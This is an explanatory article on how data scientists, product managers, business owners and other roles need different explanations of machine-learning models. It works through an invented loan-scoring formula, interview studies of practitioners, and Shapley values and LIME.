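# Why data scientists, product managers and business owners need different explanations of an AI system

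## Roles, stages and kinds of explanation in an AI project

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most of its work concerns machine-learning models, which learn their rules from past examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk of disease. People involved with a model often need to know why it produced a certain output, and the explanation they need depends a good deal on their job.

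Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant too high a risk score, so the bank refuses the loan. The data scientist who built the model wants to know whether the score reflects a real pattern in past loans or a fault, such as a mislabelled column in the data. The product manager for the bank's online loan application asks whether the refusal meets the product's requirements and what the applicant will see on the screen. The business owner, here the head of lending, asks whether the bank is turning away customers who would have repaid, and whether the bank or the customer could do anything about it. The applicant has questions too. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a paper on how to describe explanation methods, opens with a refused borrower who wants to know why the lender said no, whether the decision was fair and what would lead to a different one.

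### The loan model

The example from here on is an invented loan model, simple enough to check every number by hand. Its three inputs are yearly income, the debt ratio (the share of income that goes on repaying debts) and the number of dependents (people the applicant supports).

Risk score = 40 − 0.5 × (income in $1,000s − 50) + 1 × (debt ratio in % − 30) + 4 × (dependents − 1)

The average applicant has an income of $50,000, a debt ratio of 30% and one dependent, which makes all three brackets zero and the score 40. A score of 50 or more means refusal.

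The refused applicant, also invented, has an income of $40,000, a debt ratio of 38% and three dependents. The low income adds 5 points to the average score of 40, the debt ratio adds 8 and the two extra dependents add 8. The total is 61, which is 11 points above the limit.

The model includes the number of dependents because neither the bank nor the applicant can readily change it. A data scientist used the same input to make this point in an interview for *Who needs to know what, when?* (Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues, 2021), a study of staff at a large technology company. The model is unrealistically simple in that each input acts on its own. A real credit model would have many more inputs, and the effect of debt might depend on income, so nobody could work out a score with a quick hand calculation.

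### The people involved

Job titles vary between companies, so it is safer to define each role by its task.

| Role | Who it is | In the loan project |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | A person who builds and tests the model, including machine learning engineers and applied researchers | Fits the scoring formula to records of past loans |
| Product manager | The person responsible for the product that contains the model, who sets requirements and checks that the product meets them | Runs the online loan application |
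| Business owner | The person answerable for the business process that the model serves | Head of lending |
| Reviewer | A risk, legal, compliance or audit specialist who must approve the model | Model validator in the risk department |
| Domain expert | A person who knows the field the model is about, but not necessarily machine learning | Experienced credit analyst |
| End user | A person who works with the model's output | Loan officer |
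| Affected person | A person about whom the model's output decides something | The applicant |

Studies define these roles differently. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) counts AI product managers among the business owners. In *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2020), the business owner is whoever requests the model and sets its requirements, which in many companies is a product manager's work. Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023) group product managers, sales staff and chief technology officers as "managers" in *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*. Findings about business owners in different studies may therefore concern rather different people.

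Another approach is to ignore job titles and ask how each person stands towards the system. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, defined six such positions and worked them through a loan application:

- Creators build or own the system.
- Operators feed it inputs and read its outputs. At a lender these are the customer-facing staff.
- Executors make the decision. Tomsett and colleagues put senior staff here, because senior staff set the rule that turns a score into a refusal and the person at the counter only passes it on.
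- Decision-subjects live with the result, as the applicant does.
- Data-subjects are the earlier borrowers whose records trained the model.
- Examiners audit or investigate it, as a financial regulator might.

One person can hold several of these positions. The scheme includes past borrowers, who are missing from a list of project jobs and may not know that the bank used their data. It also shows a conflict of interest. An applicant wants to know how to get a lower score, while the lender may worry that applicants who understand the model too well will game it. If that worry is justified, an explanation that helps the applicant can make the model less useful to the head of lending.

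### The six stages of a project

An AI project passes through a series of stages known as the AI lifecycle. A widely used description is CRISP-ML(Q), which Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, drew up at Mercedes-Benz and the Technical University of Berlin. It extends an older standard for data mining that stopped at deployment. Its six stages are these:

1. **Business and data understanding.** The team agrees what the model is for, sets measures of success and checks whether good enough data exist.
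2. **Data preparation.** Data scientists select, clean and standardise the data.
3. **Modelling.** They choose a type of model and train it.
4. **Evaluation.** They test the model on data held back from training and compare the results with the measures of success. Domain experts and machine-learning experts then decide whether it can go into use.
5. **Deployment.** The team puts the model to work, tests it again under real conditions and tries it out with end users.
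6. **Monitoring and maintenance.** Someone watches for drift, a change over time in the data the model receives compared with its training data, and updates the model when its performance suffers. If wages rose across the country, for instance, $50,000 would no longer be the average income that the loan formula takes it to be.

Teams often return to earlier stages. A fault found in deployment can send the team back to data preparation, and a disappointing evaluation can end the project. In the FactSheets methodology, the business owner asks for a model, the data scientist builds it, an independent validator tests it, perhaps on different data, and an operations engineer deploys and monitors it. If the model performs poorly, the engineer may hand it back to the data scientist.

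Much of the difference between the roles' questions appears in the opening stage, where Studer and colleagues recommend setting success criteria on three levels. In their example of a factory quality check, the business criterion is a failure rate below 3%, the machine-learning criterion is accuracy above 97%, and the economic criterion is the money saved per part. At the bank, a model could meet the data scientist's criterion by predicting default accurately overall, but still create a problem for the head of lending by refusing many customers who would have repaid.

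CRISP-ML(Q) includes explainability among the requirements to settle at the start and the properties by which to judge a model. Explainability is also a separate task in evaluation, where the team looks at the inputs that influence predictions most and checks that a domain expert finds them plausible. The heading of that task mentions machine-learning practitioners and end users, but not product managers or business owners.

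### Why opaque models need explaining

People were asking computers for explanations long before modern machine learning. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied hand-written rules to problems in fields such as medicine and geology, and a developer could print out the chain of rules behind any conclusion. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) recall in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that these printouts were often hard to follow, even for developers. End users understood little of them, because experts in the field did not recognise the system's reasoning as similar to their own.

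A neural network computes its output through layers of numerical weights, and a reader can't follow its reasoning from a printout of them. According to Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, teams still choose such opaque models because they often perform better on the data at hand, need less manual preparation or come ready-made. The demand for ways to explain these models afterwards revived the field of explainable AI.

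To get an explanation, a team can either choose a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or the loan formula above, or train an opaque model and apply a separate technique to it, called a post-hoc explanation. Most post-hoc techniques only approximate the model, so the team has to consider their faithfulness, meaning how accurately the explanations reflect what the model does. Liao and Varshney note that readable models can perform about as well as opaque ones on well-structured data with meaningful inputs, which includes much credit data. Teams using large language models don't have this choice because, as Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, nobody knows how to build one that is readable by design.

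### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general. The loan model's formula is a complete global explanation. Each extra $1,000 of income lowers the score by half a point, each extra percentage point of debt ratio raises it by one, and each extra dependent raises it by four. When a model is opaque, data scientists often train a simpler model to imitate it and examine that instead. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) recommend a global explanation for a bank executive, who cares less about any one applicant than about whether the model relies on sensible factors overall.

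A local explanation accounts for a single output. It comes in several forms, and the refused loan can illustrate each of them.

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant's attributions are +5 for income, +8 for debt ratio and +8 for dependents. Anyone can read these off the formula here, but for an opaque model people have to estimate them with software such as SHAP or LIME. Feature attribution is also the kind of explanation that people in the field use most. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, about 71% had used it in a recent project, though between them they named 16 different techniques for it.

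A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the output to change. If the applicant's debt ratio had been 26% instead of 38%, the score would have been 49 and the bank would have granted the loan. Liao and Varshney match attributions to the question "why this result?" and counterfactuals to "how could I get another one?" The applicant can learn from the attributions that debt counted for 8 points, but not how much of it to pay off.

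An explanation can also consist of similar past cases. In an online demonstration that *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes, a loan officer reviewing a customer sees similar earlier customers and whether they repaid, and can compare this with their own judgement. This kind of explanation would be less useful to the applicant. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives the example of telling someone that the bank turned them down because their credit score resembled another person's, which might help an AI engineer but has little or no value to the applicant.

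Documentation records where the data came from, how the team designed and tested the model, and what the model is and isn't fit for. It doesn't explain particular outputs or try to reproduce the model's workings. AI FactSheets, a format from IBM researchers, collect these facts, and *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (2022) lists data scientists, business owners, risk officers, regulators and the people affected among their readers. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) treats documentation as a second strand of transparency, alongside explanation methods, and one aimed at people who took no part in building the system. The head of lending, for example, could learn from documentation, but not from a feature attribution, whether the training data included self-employed borrowers.

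### One word, several audiences

Researchers have never agreed on what "explainable" means. In a 2018 paper, Preece and colleagues argued that this was because several communities were using the word for their own purposes. Developers want explanations for testing and debugging. Theorists want to understand how neural networks work. Ethicists, who in the paper include lawyers, journalists and politicians as well as computer scientists, want assurance that a system is fair and that someone can be held accountable for it. Users want help deciding whether to act on an output, or justifying what they did.

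The paper relates these motives to the software engineering distinction between verification, which means checking whether the team built the system correctly, and validation, which means checking whether it built the right system. Developers and theorists are more concerned with verification, so they favour techniques that expose a model's inner workings. A post-hoc account of what the system does may be enough for users and ethicists, who are more concerned with validation.

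The researchers base this argument on experience of their own communities, not a survey, and warn that it may overgeneralise. The link between audience and technique does look loose, since feature attribution is mostly post-hoc, yet the same paper lists LIME and Shapley-based software among developers' tools. The broader claim, that people who disagree about explainability often want different things from it, has held up better. Eight years later, Zhong still finds no consensus. Some researchers treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, others treat explainability as a precondition of interpretability, and many use the words interchangeably. The choice tends to depend on the writer's discipline.

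Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a different diagnosis: the field invented methods before deciding what they were for. They had a language model answer set questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 77% as proposing a new method, but found a formal definition of the goal in only 11% and a study with human users in 11%. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The two diagnoses are compatible, since a paper that never states an explanation's purpose can easily leave out its audience. Wang, Huang and Yao (2024) describe the resulting split in *A Roadmap of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They say machine-learning researchers often overlook the audience, while researchers in human-computer interaction have studied what various audiences need without establishing which methods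 would provide it.

But the four communities are too broad for anyone running an AI project. In Preece and colleagues' example of an insurance company that uses AI to price its policies, the staff who operate the tool, the company's director and its clients all count as users. On that scheme, the head of lending, the loan officer and the refused applicant would form a single audience. Preece and colleagues also say that users contribute least to the literature on explanation.

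## What interviews found about who needs which explanation, and when

Since about 2019, research teams have been asking people who work on real AI projects what they have to explain, to whom and when. Most of these teams used semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher brings a list of topics but follows up on whatever the interviewee raises. The team then labels passages in the transcripts and groups the labels into themes. These interviews can reveal needs that nobody had thought to ask about, but they are a poor way to measure how common a need is, because the samples are small and researchers often find interviewees through personal contacts.

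### Who gets the explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists, mostly in technology and finance, whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They hoped explanations would help them debug models, spot drift, answer customers and get models through internal audits. The other thirty or so described how their organisations already used explanations. About half of them were research scientists or engineers, and a third were executives.

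Most of the explanations in use went to the engineers who worked on the model. The researchers list eight examples, five of them for machine-learning engineers and the other three for a loan officer, a risk analyst and a content moderator. None was for the people the model makes decisions about. Feature attribution was the most common kind, usually as Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Nobody reported using global explanations outside research.

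The organisations had practical reasons for keeping explanations in-house. The explanations often contradicted what domain experts knew, partly because the models had learned coincidental patterns in the data. Some took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some might have let outsiders reconstruct private training data. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium. The calculation was too slow, and when the team ran it anyway, it picked out the same few very unusual drivers for everybody.

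Lending was further along, with one company in the study producing Shapley values for banks' credit models. Loan officers could see the values, and customer-support staff could use them when talking to applicants, but applicants did not get them. At such a bank, the refused applicant in the loan example might hear from a support employee that debt had counted against the application, but would not see the 8 points.

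The researchers chose which examples to list, so five out of eight can't be read as a rate. Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice in AI, so they were probably more interested in explanation than the average company. If even they showed so little to the people affected, other companies probably showed no more.

Decker and colleagues found a similar pattern in industry three years later. They held 36 remote interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with staff at Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. Data scientists used explanations to evaluate a model, but seldom saw them as useful for building one. Some distrusted the explanation methods and relied on performance figures alone. Managers were instead interested in transparency as a way to make a product stand out, because their customers now knew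 more about AI and competition had grown.

The paper's text gives the number of data scientists interviewed as 19, but its table of interviewees gives 11. The table looks more reliable, because its entries add up to the full sample of 36 once the total in the managers' row is corrected from 7 to 8. The text may have mistakenly used the number of interviewees from industrial automation, which is also 19. The discrepancy affects how to read the results, since data scientists made up either more than half of the sample or less than a third.

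Decker and colleagues also started with eleven hypotheses, all favourable to explanations, such as "XAI improves AI testing". Questions based on such statements can invite agreement, but the interviewees did not always agree. The researchers found little support for the idea that explanations help with audits, and could not confirm that explainability was a strategic priority for companies.

### How the questions change during a project

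The question of timing comes up most clearly in two studies of people who build models. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, in fields that included banking, healthcare and transport. The interviews lasted 52 minutes on average. From them the researchers drew three groups of people around a model:

- Builders design, train and test it, and connect it to the company's data.
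- Breakers look for what is wrong with it. They include domain experts, product managers and auditors.
- Consumers use its output, like the bank staff who handle loan requests.

A business owner has no obvious place in this scheme. The head of lending, for example, might act as a breaker when setting goals for the model and as a consumer when reading its results.

Hong and colleagues found that explanation work starts before there is a model to explain. Builders went through the available data with business analysts and asked which inputs made sense. At banks, some builders worked with the compliance team to document what each input meant and why using it would be legal. In the loan example, this is when the bank should ask whether the number of dependents belongs in the model.

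While building a model, the interviewees looked at single cases, the inputs that mattered most and the differences between versions. After release, much of their trouble came from outside the model. One described trying to work out whether a fault was in the model or in the software that supplied its data, then having to find the right people to fix it.

Throughout, the interviewees put a lot of effort into winning over colleagues. A data scientist in banking said his team had more freedom in choosing models once the audit, legal and compliance teams trusted its work. Hong and colleagues conclude that people negotiate explanations with each other, and that explainability is not a fixed property of a model. Their evidence supports this well for large companies with separate audit and legal teams, but a start-up of five people may have much less to negotiate.

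In August and September 2019, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 30 staff at a single technology and consulting company, for about an hour each, about projects that analysed text. They chose people who had worked on such a project and had explained a text system to someone else. Many shared their screens to show the slides, dashboards and papers they had used in their explanations.

While building a model, the researchers and data scientists wanted to know why it behaved as it did so that they could fix it. When they presented a proof of concept, an early version meant to show a client what was possible, clients asked about the data, what the model could and couldn't do, and the law. One project used social media posts to find cases of food poisoning for a public health agency. The agency's inspectors were used to detailed reports from a telephone helpline, and the posts contained much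 less detail, so the team had to explain what the new data were. A researcher on a medical project first showed diagrams and equations to the experts she was working with, but after a few weeks she switched to examples.

After deployment, people mostly asked for an explanation when something surprised them. For example, one service produced lists of leading medical specialists, and clients came back when a name they expected was missing. People also wanted explanations they could act on.

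Dhanorkar and colleagues noticed that a general overview came first, giving everyone a common understanding, and that questions about single outputs followed once people saw the system at work. In the loan example, this order might matter because a loan officer who reads that the debt ratio added 8 points needs to know already that the comparison is with the average applicant and that 50 points means refusal.

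This can be true even though Bhatt and colleagues found nobody using global explanations. They asked about techniques that compute a global explanation from a model, while the overviews in Dhanorkar's study were mostly conversations, with slides and examples. Clients could be getting a general account of a model from a person even if nobody had deployed such a technique.

This table combines the findings of Hong's and Dhanorkar's teams. Italics mark questions reported by a colleague or supplier rather than by someone in that role.

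| Stage | Data scientist | Product manager | Business owner or client | Reviewer | Domain expert or end user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before there is a model | Which inputs make sense and will be easy to explain later? | – | *Do the inputs match what drives results in my business?* | *What does each input mean, and could it break the law?* | *Do these inputs make sense in my field?* |
| Building | Why does the model predict this, and how do I repair it? | *What does it do in outline, and how accurate is it?* | – | – | *Does it behave sensibly on the difficult cases?* |
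| Proof of concept | What data does the client have? | Does our handling of personal data meet the client's privacy rules? | *What can it do, what can't it do yet, and is it safe to use?* | *Does it meet legal requirements?* | *Will a model trained on public data work on ours?* |
| After deployment | Is the fault in the model, the data or the software around it? | Did the model make a mistake, or does the client just disagree with it? | *Can I change anything about this result?* | – | *Why isn't this the result I expected?* |

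A dash means that these two studies contain little about that role at that stage, though people in the role may still have questions then.

The stages are also less distinct in practice than in the table. For *A Conceptual Model for Implementing Explainable AI by Design* (2023), van den Berg, Kuiper and colleagues interviewed 15 people at two Dutch financial companies, an online business lender and a bank, about four uses of AI that included accepting customers and handling late payments. The researchers found 46 kinds of decision about explanations, such as which type of model to use and what to tell customers. The interviewees had difficulty saying when in the project people had made these decisions. The table may therefore be a better guide to which questions will come up than to when they will come up.

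### One project followed over six months

In *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?*, Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo (2021) studied timing by following one project at a Nordic start-up for six months during the COVID-19 pandemic. The start-up was developing a program, which the researchers call LungX, that searches chest X-rays for signs of disease and scores how far it has spread, so that hospitals can plan intensive care. The researchers held nine interviews with seven employees and read the company's plans, manuals and meeting notes.

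The interviews identified four groups with different concerns. The development team wanted to know whether the model was accurate and the data was good enough. Medical experts had to confirm that the labels on the training images and the model's findings were right. Doctors would have to decide how far to rely on the output, and the company expected them to carry the liability. Patients would bear the consequences of a mistake.

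The study shows how a team changed its explanations in response to readers. The team first laid a coloured heat map over each X-ray, but replaced it with red boxes around the suspicious areas after talking to clinicians. It also learned that radiologists at one hospital were scoring X-rays by hand because intensive-care doctors wanted a number to track a patient's progress, so it automated a similar score. The product owner, a doctor by training, expected even physicians to want different things from the program. A radiologist, who can spot common problems quickly, would mainly want a fast score, while a junior doctor in the emergency department might need help seeing the problem.

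Gerlings and colleagues conclude that people who work more closely with a model need more accurate explanations, and that for patients, ease of understanding can matter more than accuracy. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. No hospital had started using LungX, so the researchers interviewed no radiologists, intensive-care staff or patients. Some employees were doctors and knew clinical work from experience, but the company was guessing what patients need. A patient who wanted to dispute a decision might well ask for a more accurate explanation.

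### What people ask about language models

Balayn, Corti and colleagues ran the largest of these interview studies, *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (2024). They interviewed 71 people at 10 private organisations that develop or use large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The interviewees included developers, designers, product managers, business analysts, customer-service staff, lawyers, risk specialists and end users with no AI expertise. The recordings total more than 3,600 minutes, according to a companion paper, *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* (2024).

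The researchers began with people's daily work and their worries about harm, and only later asked what "explainability" and "transparency" meant to them. They then counted how often each need for information came up:

| What people wanted to know | Share |
|---|---|
| How the developers designed the language model | 53% |
| The system's reasons for arriving at an output | 47% |
| Basic facts about the language model | 24% |
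| The model's limits | 22% |
| Which inputs and added information led to an output | 20% |
| How the company handles customer data | 20% |
| Whether a language model produced the output | 18% |
| How the developers evaluated the model | 18% |
| Where errors and outputs came from | 9% |
| How customers should use the model | 9% |
| A log of inputs and outputs | 4% |
| What other teams are doing about language models | 4% |
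| The model's confidence in each output | 2% |
| Its results on fairness measures | 2% |
| Who created it | 2% |
| Whether it is open source | 2% |

The most common request was for information that belongs in documentation. Only one in five people mentioned the item in the fifth row, which is closest to feature attribution, the most popular method in Bhatt's study. Many companies now rent a language model from another company and cannot inspect it, which may be why so many questions were about the people who made it. Balayn and colleagues give the example of a legal team that has to ask an outside supplier how it collected its data.

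Developers and quality testers tended to want technical details to help them choose a model or find errors. Product managers and designers talked more about what to tell others, to win over customers or satisfy an ethics board. End users wanted to judge whether they could trust the company behind the product.

The percentages need careful handling because Balayn and colleagues don't state how many people they are based on. The total can't be all 71 people, because the table includes a figure of 2%, and one person out of 71 would round to 1% and two to 3%. All the figures fit a total of 45 people, and they also fit 55. With either total, the gap between the top two rows is three people.

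The figures for single roles are even weaker. All the end users in the count, and nobody else, wanted to know who had created the model. This need makes up only 2% overall, so the count probably included only one end user.

### Few product managers, hardly any business owners

Five of the studies describe their interviewees well enough to count them by role.

| Study | People interviewed | Product managers or product owners | Closest to a business owner |
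|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 22 | 2 | None |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | 30 | 3 | None |
| Gerlings and colleagues | 7 | 1 | The start-up's chief executive |
| Decker and colleagues | 36 | At most 6 | Sales staff and other managers |
| Van den Berg and colleagues | 15 | 1 | A business developer and a marketer |

That makes at most 13 product managers among 110 people. Up to six of them come from Decker's study, which included eight managers, two of them chief technology officers. The other six include project managers, so the true number may be lower. Bhatt's and Balayn's teams don't say how many product managers they interviewed.

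The evidence in these studies about what product managers need comes from a handful of people, and some of the 13 are unusual. One of the two in Hong's study worked on software for visualising how models work, so explanation was the purpose of the product. The other's job title was senior analytics expert. In Dhanorkar's study, 22 of the 30 interviewees were researchers or data scientists, and two of the three product managers worked on products for analysing business documents.

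The evidence on business owners is weaker, and much of it is second-hand. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed no clients, because the company's projects were confidential. Their finding that clients want explanations they can act on comes from what data scientists and product managers remembered clients saying. These interviewees dealt with clients regularly and had good reason to listen, but a supplier only hears from companies that became clients or considered it, and a client may not ask a question that nobody seems able to answer. Several interviewees also said that they avoided telling clients too much about how the technology worked, so a client's need for more detail could easily be missing from their accounts.

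The interviews at the two Dutch companies are more informative, because these companies use the models in their own business. Six of the 15 people whom van den Berg and colleagues interviewed worked in risk or compliance, as reviewers of a kind who hardly appear in the other samples. Even here, the description of what customers want came from the lender's chief technology officer. He said they don't ask about the model's inputs and only want to know why the lender made its decision.

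### What people say and what they do

Interviews are good evidence that people have the needs they describe. They are also good at showing conflicts, such as an engineer wanting to explain a model while the company wants to protect its secrets. But they can't show whether an explanation would help the person who asked for it. To find that out, researchers have to give people explanations and test what they do with them.

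Interviewees also leave things out. In Balayn's study, developers talked about each customer's rights over data when describing their work, but not when discussing explainability. Some staff at companies that used AI systems admitted they didn't know what harm the systems could do, and so didn't know what to ask. Many kinds of information that earlier researchers had considered important never came up. Balayn and colleagues conclude that asking people what they need is not enough to decide what companies must disclose. That seems right, and it applies to the other studies too. At the two Dutch companies, for example, no interviewee mentioned checking whether explanations worked, although both companies said they meant to look into it.

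Both studies recruited interviewees in ways that would have excluded a product manager who never thinks about explanation, so they probably make explanation look more important than it is to the average employee. Hong and colleagues invited people who had dealt with explaining models or had to communicate their results, then asked them to suggest others. Dhanorkar's team required experience of explaining a system.

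Most of the interviews also took place before chatbots built on language models became everyday products. The studies by Bhatt, Hong, Dhanorkar and Gerlings came out in 2020 and 2021, and the Dutch interviews date from spring 2022. Dhanorkar's interviewees did work with language, but on tasks such as sorting legal clauses or matching the names of authors, often with models they could inspect. One interviewee demonstrated a tool for finding the part of a model that linked doctors with "he" and nurses with "she", so he could remove it and retrain the model. A company that rents a model over the internet can't do this, so the findings about debugging are probably the most outdated. Surprise at an output, worry about the law and the wish for something to act on don't depend on the type of model, so there is less reason to think they have changed.

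Newer studies have tried to get closer to people's actual work. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports on 20 interviews held between April and November 2025. Researchers asked people whether they mainly used a model's output, built or checked models, or oversaw projects, and which of their tasks made explanations matter more. These questions sort people by what they do with AI, which avoids the confusion over job titles. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked survey respondents to describe one recent project, including who the explanation was for and how far it achieved its aim. Such questions are easier to answer reliably than one about needs in general. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) covers companies and universities, and its interviewers asked people to define "explainability" before asking why they wanted it and which methods they used.

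For *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), researchers watched staff at Daimler Truck think aloud while working out, writing down and checking what an AI system should be able to explain. This method shows where people get stuck without relying on what they remember months later. But participants needed at least two years' experience of AI projects and some knowledge of how to specify software, which would have excluded someone like a head of lending about to get a first AI model.

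## How data scientists use explanations to find faults

When a model produces an odd output, a data scientist has to decide what to repair. The fault may lie in the training data, the choice of inputs, the type of model or the software around it. Correcting a mislabelled column might take an afternoon, while collecting better data and retraining the model could take months. Sometimes nothing needs repair because the odd output reflects a real pattern.

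To find faults in a model, data scientists need details that most other people would find useless. For example, a data scientist who doesn't know how many random samples the explanation software drew may mistake random variation in the sampling for a fault in the model, though a refused applicant wouldn't care about that number.

### How Shapley values divide up a score

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. In a model, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the gap between the refused applicant's score and a reference score. To calculate the values, a data scientist starts from the average applicant and replaces the inputs one at a time with the refused applicant's own, noting how much each replacement changes the score. The change can depend on which inputs were replaced earlier,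 so the data scientist repeats this for every possible order and averages each input's changes.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the formula in this form:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, and d is the number of inputs. S is any group of the other inputs, including an empty one, and the sum runs over all such groups. S contains |S| inputs, and v(S) is the score when only those inputs have the applicant's values. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in score from adding input i to the group. The factorials (3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1) give the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

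The loan model has three inputs, which can be added in six orders. The debt ratio comes first in two of them and raises the score from 40 to 48. It follows only income in one order, raising the score from 45 to 53, and only the dependents in another, raising it from 48 to 56. In the remaining two it comes last and raises the score from 53 to 61. The change is 8 points every time, so the average is 8.

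The order makes no difference because the model is linear, meaning that it adds up its inputs after multiplying each by a fixed weight. For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula shrinks to this:

φᵢ = weight of input i × (applicant's value − average value)

For income this gives −0.5 × (40 − 50) = +5. The debt ratio and dependents are +8 each, as before, and the three values add up to the 21 points between 40 and 61. Shapley values always add up in this way. Inputs with interchangeable effects also have equal values, and an input that never changes the score has a value of zero. If two models are added together, their Shapley values add together too. Shapley proved that no other formula has all four properties.

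The order of the inputs matters when they interact. Suppose the bank adds a 6-point penalty for anyone with an income below $45,000 and a debt ratio above 35%, which raises the applicant's score to 67. Whichever of the two inputs comes later triggers the penalty. Averaging over the orders splits the penalty equally, so income's contribution rises from 5 to 8 points and the debt ratio's from 8 to 11.

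Correlated inputs cause a different problem, even in the original model. One version of the Shapley value uses the applicant's income and keeps the debt ratio at the average for everyone. Another uses the average debt ratio for people with that income. Suppose applicants earning $40,000 have an average debt ratio of 34%, and those with a debt ratio of 38% earn $45,000 on average. The second version then gives income 5.75 points and debt 7.25, instead of 5 and 8. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent, so a data scientist needs to know which one the software has calculated.

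The exact calculation also becomes impractical as inputs are added. Three inputs form 8 possible groups, but 20 form more than a million. The SHAP software has a fast exact method for models made of decision trees. For other models it usually works from a sample of the groups, so its output is an estimate.

### Reading the loan attribution

A data scientist looking at +5, +8 and +8 would probably ask why dependents weigh as much as debt. The formula gives each extra dependent the same effect as $8,000 less income. That could be a real pattern, since larger households have less money to spare. The number of dependents could also be a proxy for something the model lacks, such as rent, which the data scientist could fix by adding that input. Or the column could be wrong. If an old application form left the field blank and someone later filled the gaps with a 3, the model may have learned about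 customers who used the old form.

To tell these apart, the data scientist has to go back to the loan records, or retrain the model without the input and compare the two models' accuracy on data held back from training. The attribution only identifies which input to check. It describes the model, not the borrowers, so the 8 points don't mean that two more dependents made this applicant less likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey call confusing attribution with cause a major source of misinterpretation.

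The numbers also help the data scientist set priorities. Without the 8 points for dependents, the score would still be 53, so a fault in that column can't be the only reason for this refusal. Retraining might change the other weights, but the data scientist now knows to check debt and income as well. None of this would help the head of lending, who can't change how many dependents a customer has.

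### LIME and its unstable results

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, relies on the fact that a small enough piece of a curve looks straight. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the resulting scores, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original, and uses the linear model's weights as the explanation.

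The original loan model is linear, so LIME would recover its weights, including 1 for debt and 4 for dependents. The Shapley values for debt and dependents, however, are equal. Both results are correct, because LIME's numbers here are rates per unit and the Shapley values are total contributions.

With the 6-point penalty in place, LIME's explanation depends on how much the copies differ from the original. If their debt ratios all lie between 36% and 40% and their incomes stay below $45,000, every copy receives the penalty and LIME can't detect it. If the copies varied more, some would avoid the penalty and the scores would show a jump. The user has to choose how much the copies vary, but Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that nobody has specified what this setting is supposed to mean for the explanation.

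The copies are also random. One data scientist in finance told Hong and colleagues that LIME gave very different results from run to run, depending on the inputs and the random seed, which fixes the sequence of random numbers. The same person got consistent results from SHAP, but didn't think that was good enough, because SHAP also makes estimates. Fixing the seed would make LIME's results repeatable but no more accurate.

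### Cases, inputs and rival models

Many of Hong's interviewees had experimented with these tools and felt uneasy about them. They usually tested models more broadly. Often with help from domain experts, they collected test cases for which they already knew how the model should behave, and they looked for unusual cases where it might fail. At the bank, a useful test would be a pair of applicants who differ only in their number of dependents.

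They also ranked the inputs by importance, and the less important ones could be more informative. One consultant said the strongest inputs tended to be rather obvious, while the fifth or sixth could reveal something new that the business might influence. A data scientist who only checks whether the top inputs look sensible could miss this.

Much of the work was comparing models, for example an old version with a new one, or versions with different inputs. Many interviewees considered these comparisons essential, but Hong and colleagues found no established method or common tools for making them.

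To study how data scientists interpret models, Hohman, Head and colleagues, in *Gamut*, built an interactive tool with machine-learning experts and watched professional data scientists use it. The participants had various reasons for interpreting a model and often had to balance simplicity against completeness. Several asked to use the tool in their own work, which shows that they wanted it but not that it improved their judgement.

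### Whether the tools help data scientists

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could use explanation tools to find faults. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems, then built these problems into a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, they imitated missing values that had been filled in badly by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, which produced a spike in the predictions at 38.

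The researchers watched 11 people at a large technology company explore the model. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. Everyone received a printed tutorial and answered questions about the inputs concerned.

| Problem | People who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 |
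| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| The age of 38 stands in for other ages | 4 |
| Two inputs record the same information about education | 3 |
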